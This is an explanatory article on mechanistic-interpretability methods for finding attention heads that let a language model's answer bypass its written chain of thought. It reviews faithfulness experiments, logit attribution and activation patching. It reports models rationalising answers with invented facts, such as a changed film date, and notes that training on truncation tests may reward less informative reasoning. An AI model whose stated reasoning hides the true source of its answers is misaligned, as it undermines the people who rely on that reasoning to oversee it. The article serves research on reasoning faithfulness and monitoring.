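# Attention heads that bypass chain-of-thought reasoning

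## How an answer can bypass the written reasoning

A large language model can answer a question at once, or it can write out some working first. Researchers call that working the chain of thought, or CoT. Many current models write one because they are prompted or trained to. Doing so raises accuracy on many problems, especially in mathematics and logic. People can also inspect the text for a wrong step that may explain a wrong answer, or for a harmful plan before the model acts on it.

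A model's answer need not come from its written reasoning, although inspecting that reasoning for the source of the answer assumes that it does. The question is still part of the input when the model answers. The model can take its answer from the question, from a hint in the prompt or from facts it learned in training, whatever the written reasoning says. Any information that travels from the prompt to the answer has to pass through attention heads, the components that move information from one place in a text to another. Researchers have therefore begun to look for the heads that carry information to the answer without using the written reasoning.

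### Inside the model at the moment it answers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short groups of digits. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector of a few thousand numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token alone. It then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model, and the components in each layer add their output to it.

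Those components are of two kinds. An attention head connects positions. It compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that are positive and sum to one. It then takes a transformed copy of each of those vectors and adds the weighted sum to the current position's residual stream:

head output at position i = Σ a(i, j) · W x(j), summed over all positions j up to i

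Here x(j) is the vector at position j, a(i, j) is the weight the head gives it, and W is a matrix fixed by training. The weights determine where the head reads from, and W determines what it copies. The other component is the MLP, a feed-forward block that transforms the vector at its own position and adds the result back. It has no access to other positions, so it can combine two numbers only after heads have brought them together.

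After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called the logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The first token of the final answer therefore depends on the vector at one position, the answer position. Apart from the token already at that position, whatever influences the prediction must get there through heads that read from earlier in the text.

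### Two routes to the same number

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model to add 264 and 964. The model split 964 into 900 and 64, added 900 to 264 to get 1164, then added 64 and wrote 1228. When asked for its answer, it gave 1228.

A head at the answer position can produce that answer by copying the number from the last line of the working. That line depended on 1164, which depended on the question, so the question influenced the answer through the written steps. We can call this the text route. There is also a direct route, in which heads at the answer position read 264 and 964 from the question and MLPs add them there, so the working makes no difference. Both routes can operate at the same time because every component adds to the same vector, and the score for 1228 then contains a contribution from each.

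Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the same structure with three variables, the prompt (P), the chain of thought (C) and the answer (A), connected by one path P → C → A and a second path P → A. The second path always exists because the prompt stays in the context, where later positions can attend to it. How much of the answer comes through this direct path varies from case to case. For reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they write a shorter explanation, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds the deliberation as a fourth variable, which creates more paths to the answer.

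A direct route from question to answer can pass through the positions that hold the reasoning text. Each of these positions has its own residual stream, and attention heads there can attend to the question. For example, the model could compute part of the sum at the position of a comma in the reasoning, store it in the comma's vector, and pass it to the answer position later. This route counts as direct because it does not depend on the content of the reasoning.

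Accuracy doesn't show whether the model took its answer from the written working or directly from the question, because both routes give 1228. They can be distinguished only by making them give different answers, for instance by changing 1164 to 1174 in the working and 1228 to 1238 in its last line. If the model then answers 1238, that is evidence that it used the working, while 1228 suggests that it used the question.

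A model can always answer without relying on its written reasoning, but the computation it can do this way is limited. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe depth as the main constraint, because a model with a fixed number of layers can perform only so many dependent steps before it must output a token. Written reasoning gets round this limit by feeding each intermediate result back in as input. A model may well be able to add two numbers in a single pass, but it is much less likely to manage sixteen. Lanham and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they varied the number of terms from two to sixteen. Models gave the same answer with and without written reasoning more often when the sums were easier and the models were larger.

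### What happens to the answer when the text changes

Researchers came to suspect that models use the direct route from question to answer after experiments in which they altered the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, ran four such tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

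In one test, called early answering, researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer each time. If the model already gave its final answer halfway through, the second half of the reasoning did not change it. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of elementary science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

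In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. The altered text plainly influenced the answer to one AQuA problem, where the correct answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The inserted sentence had 20% in place of 24%, and the model then calculated 6%. That was not an option, and the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was listed.

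For both tests, the score in the table is zero when the edits never change the answer and rises the more often they do. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy the reasoning added.

| Question set | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.32 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.02 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.77 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.69 |
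| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.38 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.71 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.28 |
| ARC (Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.77 |

The gain in accuracy from written reasoning is a poor predictor of how much the answers depend on it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by about one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except AQuA. On HellaSwag, where the task is to complete a passage, reasoning changed some answers and lowered accuracy overall.

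The remaining two tests checked for influences on the answer that a reader of the text would miss. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the extra positions alone let the model do useful computation, but accuracy did not rise. They also had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question, in case the exact phrasing encoded hidden information, and accuracy stayed about the same.

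The earlier result with dots has held up least well. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) finds that filler tokens now improve accuracy across several tasks, models and kinds of filler. The benefit grows with the length of the filler, then levels off and declines. A model that gains from dots is computing something in the vectors at positions whose tokens are irrelevant to the task, as with the comma in the addition example, but on a larger scale.

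Early answering, by contrast, still gives similar results. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, repeated the test on open reasoning models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families, first forcing an answer before any reasoning. That first answer never changed in 50% to 68% of cases on multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 31% on problems with a numeric answer. Part of the gap may come from luck, since a correct guess is more likely among four options than when the answer is a number.

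If an answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed, the model can manage without the text, but it may still use the text when it is there. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small open models on four tasks with two possible answers each. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers flipped in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They also substituted reasoning that argued for the wrong answer. On one task, spotting anachronisms in statements about history, this flipped more than half the answers in every model, even though reasoning contributed less to accuracy on this task than on the others.

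Cox and colleagues take the ellipsis result as evidence that the answer often exists before the reasoning. As further evidence, they found that a simple linear classifier could predict the eventual answer from the residual stream at the last token before the reasoning begins. The classifier ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case at least 98% of the time on anachronisms, and between 69% and 88% of the time on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. A direct route could carry this early answer to the output, but these results do not show that the model used such a route in an ordinary run. The model may instead have written its reasoning to fit the early answer and then followed the text.

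Truncation can also mislead when the answer does change. *CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting the text removes information along with reasoning steps, so the model may mostly be guessing when it gives a different answer. In training, a model rewarded for sensitivity to truncation may learn to write less informative reasoning.

Inserting errors avoids part of this problem, since the text stays in place. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut off the rest, and had the model continue from the altered step. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 22.3% on exam questions (MMLU) and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The kind of edit differed between these sets, which makes the rates harder to compare.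 But when the edits were all numerical errors, the rate still rose from 3.9% on GSM8K to 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. The model relied more on the text when its own competence at the task was lower, much as Lanham and colleagues had suspected.

The 3.9% is weaker evidence of bypassing than it seems, because Jia and Mu let the model write the rest of its reasoning after the error, as Lanham and colleagues did in their version. Suppose the working on 264 + 964 now contains 1174, and the model continues with "+ 64 = 1228". It has ignored the written 1174, but its final answer may still be copied from the 1228 it wrote next. The test cannot distinguish bypassing one written step from bypassing the text at the answer position.

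The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs in the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in each reasoning text after which the model's answer no longer changes, and corrupts numbers before or after it. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, corruption at a rate of 20% left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs when it came before that point and in 95% when it came after. A model can thus use the first part of its reasoning to reach an answer and continue writing after the answer is settled.

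### Cause and description

These experiments try to measure what is usually called faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) treats faithfulness as the degree to which the stated steps correspond to the mechanisms the model used.

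That definition covers both whether the text caused the answer and whether the text describes what caused it. Much confusion in this literature comes from treating these as the same question. Editing experiments address the first, and Jia and Mu explicitly make no claim about the second.

Written reasoning can cause a model's answer and still misdescribe where the answer came from. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model argued for "yes" both times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this with the release dates of two films, changing one film's date to support its answer. By the study's criteria, 3% to about 20% of question pairs showed such a pattern, depending on the model. The invented date may well have led to the "yes" through the text. But if a leaning towards "yes" led the model to invent the date, the text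 never mentions that leaning. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the direction of causation. A change of wording might alter which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then decide the answer. The researchers think it more likely that the model rationalises an answer it already favours, partly because the bias is systematic across whole groups of questions.

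Conversely, a model could settle on its answer before writing anything and then accurately explain how it got there. Lanham and colleagues allow for this, noting that reasoning produced after the fact is not necessarily unfaithful.

Two tests can give opposite results on the same reasoning because they ask different questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes cases in which the prompt contained a hint and an earlier test had classed the reasoning as unfaithful, and replaces that reasoning with an ellipsis. If the answer changes, the reasoning counts as faithful under the second test, since the answer depended on it. Jia and colleagues try to address both concerns by requiring that changing the reasoning changes the answer (necessity) and that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known (completeness, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0 in information-theoretic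 notation). Neither condition implies the other. For example, reasoning can be necessary and still leave out something in the prompt that affected the answer.

Whether an answer bypasses the written reasoning is a causal question, the kind that experiments on attention heads can address most directly. Lanham and colleagues wrote that the main limitation of their tests was the lack of a separate view of the process inside the model. Researchers have that view in an open model, where they can measure how much attention weight a head at the answer position gives to the question and how much to the written reasoning. These weights alone don't establish a bypass, because the vector at a position in the reasoning may hold information that came straight from the question. To call a head a shortcut head, researchers also have to change the reasoning text and check that the head's contribution to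 the answer stays the same.

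## What makes an attention head a shortcut head

A shortcut head has to meet three conditions. It has to be independent of the reasoning text, its output has to affect which answer the model gives, and its contribution has to depend on the question, favouring a different answer when the question has a different answer. If the model takes its answer from a hint, the contribution has to depend on the hint instead.

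Many heads are independent of the reasoning text without being shortcut heads. A head that tracks whether a bracket is still open adds almost nothing to the score for 1228, whatever the reasoning text contains. Another head might slightly favour answers that begin with 1 in every sum, because numbers often begin with 1. That head affects the answer but carries no information about 264 + 964.

Research on how models recall facts has found both informative and uninformative heads. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. Some heads, called subject heads, read from the subject and raise the scores of things associated with it. One raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" even when the prompt asks for his country. Subject heads resemble shortcut heads because they follow one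 part of the input and largely ignore another. Other heads, called relation heads, read from the words "is in the country of" and raise the names of many countries, and which countries they raise hardly depends on the subject. Relation heads help the model answer, but they do not identify Italy as the Colosseum's country. A head that raises the score of every number because the question asks for a sum would be similarly independent of the working, and it would not be a shortcut head either.

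### Measuring a head's push towards an answer

To apply the conditions, researchers need a number for each head's contribution. A common method is direct logit attribution, which splits the model's score for a token into the parts that each component added. Call the stored vectors that the model uses to score the first tokens of two possible answers u(A) and u(B). The logit difference, which is the score for A minus the score for B, is then the final vector multiplied by u(A) − u(B). Each head's share of it is the head's own output multiplied by the same difference:

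c = (u(A) − u(B)) · head output = Σ a(j) · (u(A) − u(B)) · W x(j), summed over source positions j

As before, a(j) is the attention weight on position j, x(j) is the vector there, and W determines what the head copies. A positive c favours answer A and a negative c favours answer B. Because c is a sum over source positions, researchers can group its terms by where they come from:

c = c(question) + c(reasoning) + c(answer prefix)

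The answer prefix is the wording between the reasoning and the answer, such as "The answer is". Instructions or worked examples in the prompt can form further groups. Chughtai and colleagues split contributions this way between the subject and the rest of the phrase, and classed a head as a subject head if the subject's share averaged more than ten times the share from the rest. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up contributions over two spans of a prompt, and *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives a similar procedure that reports each span's share of the total.

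This measure includes what a head writes as well as where it reads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates the difference with two heads that both read the words "Eiffel Tower" when the correct answer is "Yuki", the name of a character. One head gives those words an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score for "Yuki", while the other gives them a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that score.

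They also tested whether choosing heads by their contribution rather than their attention matters in practice. They used questions about a fact buried in a long text, worded so that matching words would not find it, and scored each head by how much more it pushed towards the answer from the relevant sentence than from elsewhere. Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero, while switching off the top 50 ranked by attention weight alone left it at 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, however, switching off 20 heads chosen by attention alone did more damage than switching off 20 chosen by contribution.

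Attention patterns can therefore help identify candidate heads, but they don't establish what those heads do. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) ranks heads in three small reasoning models by how much they attend to the reasoning while the model writes its answer. Some of the top heads in early layers spread their attention almost evenly over earlier tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. Others followed the reasoning closely as the model wrote the answer, which makes them good candidates for reasoning-reading heads.

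Direct logit attribution involves two simplifications that affect how to read c. First, the model rescales the final vector by its size before computing scores. This size varies a little between prompts, as Chughtai and colleagues point out, so c can shift slightly even if a head writes the same thing. Second, the logit difference cancels anything that raises both answers equally. Researchers who compare two names therefore miss the heads that make the model produce a name at all, and for a sum they would miss the heads that make it produce a number. That is acceptable when they want to know where a particular answer comes from.

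### Crossing two questions with two reasoning texts

The split by source position shows where a head reads, which can differ from what its contribution depends on. The question comes before the reasoning, so the vectors at its positions are the same whatever working follows. But the weights that a head gives to those positions depend on the vector at the answer position, and earlier layers may already have copied information from the working into that vector. The working could therefore determine whether a head copies 264 or 964, even if the head reads only from the question. Chughtai and colleagues saw this kind of indirect dependence in some subject heads, whose attention varied with the rest of the prompt.

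A more direct test is to change the question and the reasoning separately. Let question A be 264 + 964, with the answer 1228, and question B be 1264 + 964, with the answer 2228. Each comes with its own correct working. Researchers can combine both questions with both workings, add the same answer prefix each time, and run the model on all four prompts. Write c(question, text) for a head's push towards answer A over answer B. Two averages summarise the results:

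question effect = [c(A,A) + c(A,B) − c(B,A) − c(B,B)] / 2

text effect = [c(A,A) + c(B,A) − c(A,B) − c(B,B)] / 2

The table below is an illustration with invented numbers for four heads.

| Head | c(A,A) | c(A,B) | c(B,A) | c(B,B) | Question effect | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the question | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Follows the text | 1.5 | −1.4 | 1.3 | −1.6 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
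| Constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Uneven | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The head that follows the question pushes towards 1228 for question A and towards 2228 for question B, whichever working the prompt contains. If it also affects the model's answer, it is a shortcut head. The head that follows the text is a reasoning-reading head, since its push reverses whenever the working changes. Mismatched prompts are needed to distinguish the two, because in ordinary runs, where the working belongs to the question, both heads favour A in the (A,A) column and B in the (B,B) column by similar amounts.

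The constant head is the formal version of the head that favours answers beginning with 1. It has no text effect, but also no question effect.

The uneven head has a text effect of zero, even though it pushes three times as hard towards the question's answer with text A as with text B. The differences for the two questions have opposite signs, so they cancel in the average. This could easily happen in a real model, because a head's attention weights sum to one and a working that attracts more attention leaves less for the question. To rule out such cancellation, researchers should compare the two texts separately for each question. For the head that follows the question, this comparison gives 0.1 for each question.

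Real heads will often fall between these cases. Chughtai and colleagues found mixed heads that read from both the subject and the relation, with a useful contribution from each. There is no agreed cutoff for how small the text effect must be. Their factor of ten could serve as one, though they applied it to source positions rather than to the effects of changing the input. The importance of c depends on the model's total logit difference. A push of 2.1 matters a great deal if the total is 3, and much less if it is 20.

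A result from two questions is weak evidence about a head's general behavior. Researchers need many pairs of questions, with answers that begin with different tokens, and several kinds of change to the working. For instance, a head that helps copy the answer would respond to a change in the last number but perhaps not to earlier changes. Mismatched prompts are also unusual inputs, and some heads may react to the contradiction itself. Even with good data, the "shortcut head" label applies only to a particular task, since the same head may do something else on another.

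### Heads that act through later heads

Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct contribution to the answer score. A head in an early layer may write information that a later head uses to produce the answer. The early head's c can then be close to zero even though the answer depends on that head.

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, found such a division of labour in Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers. They gave it puzzles about invented creatures, with statements such as "Lempuses are tumpuses" and "Max is a lempus". In the first half of the model, heads moved information between the positions of related creatures. The heads that wrote the next word of the reasoning or answer all appeared from about the 16th layer onwards. A search based only on direct contributions to the next word would find these later heads but miss the earlier ones that supplied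 them with information.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports that, in a much smaller transformer trained to continue number sequences, heads in the middle layer wrote in directions that barely affected the output. Heads in the last layer appeared to push the output away from the correct result.

A large direct contribution also does not guarantee that a head matters. Gema and colleagues switched off up to 50 heads that contributed strongly to the correct answer, but mostly from parts of the text unrelated to the relevant fact. Performance was about the same as after switching off random heads. They also compared their ranking with one based on activation patching, which measures how the output changes when researchers swap a head's activation between runs. The top ten heads in the two rankings had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.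 They therefore claim that their selected heads matter as a group, without claiming that each head matters on its own.

The conditions for a shortcut head still make sense for heads that act indirectly. Researchers would replace c with the change in the logit difference that the head causes through all later components, and compare that change across the same four prompts. Measuring it requires intervening on the head, which is also the only way to establish the condition that the head affects the answer.

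### Information that the words do not contain

In the earlier addition example, a comma in the reasoning stores part of the sum. If a head at the answer position reads that comma, the split by source position attributes the head's push to the reasoning. Crossing questions and texts classifies the head correctly. When the question changes from A to B and the text stays the same, the model computes a new vector for the comma, and the head's push changes. The head therefore belongs to a direct route by the definition used here.

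This works only if the model processes the reasoning afresh after each question. If researchers saved time by reusing the vectors the model had stored for text A when it followed question A, those vectors would carry information about question A, and the analysis would wrongly attribute that information's effect to the text.

*MEMENTO* (2026) has some of the clearest evidence that these vectors carry more information than their words. It describes models trained to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. Later tokens can attend to the summary but not to the block. The model can still see the block while it writes the summary, so the summary's vectors may hold details that its wording leaves out. In a comparison using a version of Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept each summary's wording but had the model recompute its vectors without access to the block. Accuracy on the 30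 problems of AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

Some of that fall may have occurred because the model had learned to use summary vectors computed with the block in view, and the recomputed vectors were unfamiliar to it. This kind of training also rewards storing information in the summary's vectors more than ordinary training does. The extra information came from earlier written reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the vectors carried an answer directly from the question.

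Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, looked for solutions in the hidden states of two ordinary open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model solve school mathematics problems step by step. Then they asked it for an answer without steps, and replaced the vector at the last position of the new prompt with one from a position in the earlier reasoning. Without the replacement, the models answered 8.7% and 19.8% of problems correctly. For more than 99% of problems, at least one replacement led to the correct answer, including many that the original reasoning had gotten wrong.

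That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a problem counts as solved if any replacement works, and the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half the model's layers. A typical replacement succeeded in roughly a fifth to a third of cases, depending on the layers. Random vectors of the same size gave the correct answer in 20.7% of the cases where a real vector had worked.

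It is also unclear what the successful vectors contained. In Llama, vectors from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time and vectors from the results of calculations only 19.2%, the opposite of what one would expect if the vectors supplied a finished answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that vectors from verbs and names tended to make the model write out its reasoning, while those from mathematical tokens tended to produce a short answer that was usually wrong. So a successful vector may often have worked by making the model reason again. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites their result as evidence that hidden states often hold more than the output shows. Its own intervention, which rotates one hidden state per question, also makes a model reason when prompted for a direct answer, though with far fewer tokens. Neither experiment shows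 that a head at the answer position reads such information in an ordinary run.

### The part played by MLPs

When attention heads bring 264 and 964 to the answer position and MLPs there add them, the MLPs raise the score for 1228. The heads may contribute almost nothing to that score directly, even though they supplied the numbers.

Researchers can calculate c for an MLP and compare it across the four prompts, as they do for a head. They cannot split it by source position, because an MLP transforms the whole vector at once and mixes what different heads have added to it. A large question effect and a small text effect in an MLP would indicate that the direct route is active, but would not identify the heads that feed it.

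In their work on factual recall, Chughtai and colleagues treat MLPs as a separate mechanism that boosts many answers of the right type, adding to the contributions of the heads. Dutta and colleagues used invented creatures partly to limit the influence of MLPs, which are thought to store much of what a model has memorised. A model has no memorised facts about an invented creature such as a lempus. They list not examining the role of MLPs as a limitation of their study. On questions about real people and places, where a model can draw on its memory, a map of heads alone could omit the component that produces the answer.

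A shortcut pathway may include early heads that bring parts of the question together, MLPs that compute with them and late heads that deliver the result. Several heads may also do the same job. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews research on removing heads and explains why this redundancy makes the importance of a single head ambiguous. If two heads in a shortcut pathway are interchangeable, removing either has little effect, so each can appear unimportant when researchers test it alone, even though removing both may have a large effect.

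### Heads that shorten the reasoning

The term "shortcut heads" is easily confused with "short reasoning heads", which is what *ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls heads that make a model write less reasoning. The three models it studied, all distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote very little reasoning and then got easy problems wrong.

To find the heads responsible, they collected responses with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning and others with fewer than 100. They averaged the residual stream over the reasoning positions in each group and subtracted the short average from the long one. The result is a direction v, scaled to length one, that represents longer reasoning. Each head then gets a score:

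short reasoning score = −v · (head's average output over the reasoning positions of short responses)

A high score means the head pushes the residual stream towards the state typical of short reasoning. Sun and colleagues edited the weights of the highest-scoring 2% of heads so the heads could no longer write in this direction. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 90.8% to 93.5% in the 14-billion-parameter model and from 82.3% to 89.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, the average length of the shortest 5% of GSM8K responses grew from about 77 tokens to 95. The average length of all responses changed by only a few per cent.

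The score resembles direct logit attribution, since both multiply a head's output by a chosen direction. But Sun and colleagues measured the heads while the model was writing its reasoning, using a direction that represents reasoning length. Direct logit attribution measures a head at the answer position, using a direction that separates two answers. A model with active short reasoning heads may write two lines of working and take its answer from the second, while a model that writes several thousand tokens can still take its answer from the question.

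Some short reasoning heads could also be shortcut heads, since a model that writes very little has less text to draw on and may rely more on the question. To check this, researchers would have to measure a head's effect on the answer while varying the question and the reasoning separately. *ThinkEdit* reports accuracy and length, which don't show whether the answer depends on the question or the reasoning.

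## Finding candidate heads by swapping activations between runs

Researchers can calculate a head's direct contribution to an answer from a single run of the model. To learn how the head affects the answer through later components, they have to change its output and see what happens. The standard method is activation patching, in which they run the model on two prompts and copy one component's output from one run into the other.

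### Two runs and one swap

Take 264 + 964 as the clean prompt, with the answer 1228, and 264 + 364 as the corrupted prompt, with the answer 628. The prompts differ in a single digit, so any difference between the runs comes from that digit. They also have the same number of tokens, so each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The earlier pairing with 1264 + 964 would fail here in a model that splits numbers into digits, because the extra digit shifts everything after it. The procedure then has four steps:

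1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head at every position.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference between 1228 and 628.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one head's output at one position with the stored output from the clean run. Every later component now works from the altered residual stream.
4. Record the logit difference again.

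The result is usually a fraction, where M is the logit difference or another measure of the answer:

restored fraction = (M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 after the swap, this one head restores 3/8 of the gap. Repeating the swap for every head and position shows where the model holds the information that distinguishes 1228 from 628.

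The same swap can test for shortcut heads when the prompts include written working. The original run has question A and A's working. The first test replaces a head's output at the answer position with its output from a run that has question B but A's working. If the score for A's answer falls, the head carries information about the question that does not depend on the words of the working. The second test takes the replacement from a run that has question A but B's working. This swap changes the answer score if the head reads the working, but not if it is a shortcut head.

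### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Patching can run in either direction. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the answer. The reverse, copying corrupted activations into a clean run, tests whether the answer depends on the clean ones. The two tests can give opposite results for the same head.

If two heads each carry the complete answer, restoring either one recovers it, while corrupting either one has little effect. Suppose instead that the corrupted question changes both numbers, and that one head carries 264 to the answer position while another carries 964. Both heads must then be restored to recover the answer, but corrupting either one is enough to lose it.

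| Arrangement | Restoring one head | Corrupting one head |
|---|---|---|
| Each head carries the whole answer | Answer returns | Answer survives |
| Each head carries one of the two numbers | Answer stays wrong | Answer is lost |

A search that only corrupts clean runs can miss a shortcut pathway that contains a spare head, and self-repair by later components makes this more likely. A search that only restores corrupted runs can miss a pathway whose heads work together. Patching several heads at once helps with both problems, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

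A head that restores the answer is also "sufficient" only in combination with everything the corrupted run still computes correctly. If the corrupted prompt is 264 + 364, the model still has 264, the plus sign and most of the other number, so the head may have supplied only one digit.

### Separating a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, both direct and indirect. Path patching separates the two by letting the change travel along one chosen path and blocking it along all others.

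To measure an early head's direct effect, researchers replace its output in the corrupted run with its output from the other run, and hold every later component's output at its value before the swap. The change can then reach the answer scores only through the residual stream. The resulting change in the scores equals the difference between the head's direct logit attribution in the two runs, apart from a small correction for the final rescaling.

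To measure an early head's effect through one later head, researchers give only the later head an input containing the early head's swapped output and let it recompute. They then put the later head's new output into the corrupted run and record the answer scores. If the total effect on the logit difference is 3.0, the direct effect is 0.2 and the effect through the later head is 2.5, the early head affects the answer mostly through the later one. The effects of separate paths need not add up to the total, because later components respond nonlinearly to their inputs.

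Path patching can separately test how an earlier output affects a later head's query, keys and values. The head computes its query from the vector at its own position, and its keys and values from the vectors at the positions it reads. How well the query matches each key determines how much the head copies from that position, and the value determines what it copies. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) treats the three as separate connections. Patching only the query would reveal a head that reads only from the question but depends on the working to select 264 or 964.

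Testing at this level of detail takes a lot of compute. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 507,904 pairs of an earlier and a later head. With three kinds of connection for each pair, there are about 1.5 million paths, even if every head acts at the same position.

### Estimating the effect with a gradient

Even without testing separate paths, exhaustive patching is slow. With 1,024 heads and 200 reasoning tokens, testing every head at every token takes 204,800 forward passes (complete runs through the layers) for one pair of prompts.

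Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. The gradient of M with respect to a head's output gives the rate at which M changes as each number in that output changes. Multiplying the rates by the size of the swap predicts its effect:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of M in the corrupted run

A single backward pass from M yields the gradient for every head at every position. The estimate also needs two forward passes to obtain the activations. Since a backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, the method reduces compute here by a factor of about 50,000.

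The estimate assumes that M changes at a constant rate from the corrupted activation to the clean one. This is reasonable for small differences but can fail badly for large ones. Attention weights are a common source of error. Suppose a head's matching score for 264 is 8 points above that of the only alternative, which gives 264 a weight of 0.9997. Near that value the weight hardly responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient predicts that lowering the score by 10 points will reduce the weight by about 0.003. The weight actually drops to 0.12. The estimate can therefore make an important head look unimportant if it attends strongly to one number.

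Haklay and colleagues avoid this error. When they swap a query, key or value, they recalculate the head's output exactly, and use the gradient only to estimate how the new output affects the answer. The estimate can still go wrong in later layers, but approximation has not clearly been a handicap in practice. They cite earlier work by Syed and colleagues in which a gradient method for finding important connections outperformed a greedy search that patched each one directly. It is sensible to use the estimate to shortlist heads, and then to patch those heads directly.

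### Runs with and without reasoning do not line up

To study written reasoning, the obvious runs to compare are one in which the model writes out its reasoning and one in which it answers at once. Unlike the runs on the arithmetic prompts above, these two match only at the question and the answer position. The first may have 200 tokens between the question and the answer, while the second has none. A head's output at the 90th reasoning token therefore has no counterpart in the run without reasoning, and there is no obvious position at which to insert it.

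One remedy is to keep the reasoning in both runs and edit it without changing its length. For example, changing 1164 to 1174 and 1228 to 1238 keeps every token at the same position, so researchers can patch any head at any position. Activations before the first edited digit are identical in the two runs, so researchers can skip those positions.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, decided against such edits because changing numbers or operators may, they argue, interfere with the reasoning mechanism itself as well as change the content. An edited working contains a mistake, which a model may process differently from ordinary working. This objection is serious for a study of what writing out the reasoning adds. It is less serious in a search for shortcut heads, which requires a change of content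 anyway. Using correct working for another question of the same length avoids the arithmetic mistake, although the working still contradicts the question.

Haklay and colleagues address a related problem that arises when combining results from many prompts. They look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. Automatic methods often add up each connection's scores over all positions, so a connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals zero and ranks last. Adding can also favour a connection with small effects at many positions over one with a large effect at a single position.

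To measure both errors, they ranked connections in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, on a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. Allowing scores to cancel between positions changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, while rankings made by a single method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. The preference for many small effects changed 17.5% of the top connections, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

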